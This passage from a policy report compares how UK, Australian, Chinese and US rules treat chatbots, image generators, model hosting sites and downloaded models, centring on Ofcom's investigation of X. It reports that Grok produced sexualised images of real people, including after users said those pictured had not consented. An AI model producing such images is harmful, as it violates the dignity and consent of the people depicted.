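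The homework company is in the weaker position in either case. As the seller of the finished product, it may be liable to the family even for a defect in the model, and its contract may prevent it from recovering the money from the developer. It also lacks the developer's training records and internal tests, which are the best evidence of such a defect. A small app maker should therefore keep its own records of requests, answers and safety tests, although these are sensitive when the users are children.

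### Ofcom's investigation of X

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects the law to be fully in effect by mid-2027. Services it covers must assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to prevent it and remove it quickly when they find out about it.

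Ofcom (2026), the UK regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, while Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of real people. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in qualifying revenue, the maximum fine would be $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies to stop serving a site or broadband providers to block it.

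The Act did not let Ofcom investigate xAI for illegal pictures that people made with Grok's own website or app. In its update of 3 February 2026, Ofcom said that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally doesn't cover a picture that the chatbot made without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or other users can see it. The Act's duty on pornography requires services to keep children out, but doesn't require them to get the consent of the person pictured.

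Two identical pictures from the same model could therefore create different duties under the Act. X had to deal with a picture as illegal content if Grok posted it in a reply on the platform, but nobody had that duty if someone made the same picture in the standalone app and saved it. The distinction has some basis, since public pictures usually do more harm, but people can post private ones later.

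By October, Ofcom had begun to decide whether X broke the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. X then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints. The article also cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people pictured had not consented.

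The UK government now wants to close the gap for standalone chatbots. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it the power to do so, and on 8 December it opened a consultation on how to use that power. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) gives a closing date of 26 January 2027 and says regulations will go to Parliament in 2027. The proposals also cover AI agents and image, video and audio generators. Until then, adding web search to a chatbot can bring it under the Online Safety Act, even if the search makes its answers safer.

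### Australia's codes

Australia's rules already cover one-to-one chatbots. Since 9 March 2026, industry codes registered with the eSafety Commissioner have required companies to keep children away from chatbot conversations that are sexually explicit or encourage self-harm or disordered eating. A companion service with a high risk of such content may have to check users' ages before giving them access. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Related codes place duties on app stores and device makers too.

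An older standard, in force since December 2024, covers the most serious illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material. It binds high-risk generative AI services and, at a lower layer, the sites that distribute models. In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about Australians misusing models from the site. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that the models they upload will be misused.

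A hosting site is more like an app store than an API owner. It can remove a model built to make fake nude images of people, so that fewer newcomers find it, but it can't control copies people have already downloaded.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would require permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let people abroad use it through a website, app or API. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

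China's export rules would control where the weights go but would not cover what foreign users do with the service. The British approach is almost the reverse, because Ofcom can act against what a service shows to users but has little power over the weights. The difference comes from what each government wants to protect. A user in Brazil who asks a chatbot a question doesn't get the technology, but a company that installs the model in a Brazilian data centre might copy or change it.

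Because online access is exempt, a foreign competitor can still imitate a Chinese model through distillation, and the Chinese company would have to detect this itself.

China's domestic rules cover companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, including through an API. Since August 2023, these companies have been responsible for the legality of their training data and the content their services produce. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content and add a mark to the file's metadata. Before listing an app, app stores must ask the developer whether it generates content with AI and check the labelling. These safeguards also serve censorship, because the rules prohibit political content as well as fraud and pornography. A company can use the same classifier to block all three, which is the danger that critics of shared safeguards warn about.

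### A downloaded model on a private computer

Few of these duties apply once someone has downloaded a model and runs it on their own. SB 53 binds the developer before and during release, but only if the model is large enough. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether doing so brings them under New York's law, because the training total includes later fine-tuning. But SB 53's penalty clause wouldn't cover a person or company with less than $500 million in revenue.

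The chatbot laws apply only where an operator offers the service to somebody else, so they don't cover a person chatting with a model on their own laptop. An operating system may send an age signal, but a program the user wrote won't necessarily request it. Someone injured by a downloaded model could try to sue its developer, who would probably answer that the user had changed the product after release. That defence should be weaker if the change was quick, cheap and widely known, but the question did not arise in Garcia or Raine.

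Criminal law covers some of the remaining cases, because it applies to users however they access a model. Since 6 February 2026, it has been illegal in the UK to create intimate images of people without their consent, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody shares them. It is also illegal to possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones. The police can enforce these laws against someone who uses a downloaded model, but they first have to learn that the images exist, and there is no API owner or app maker to report them.
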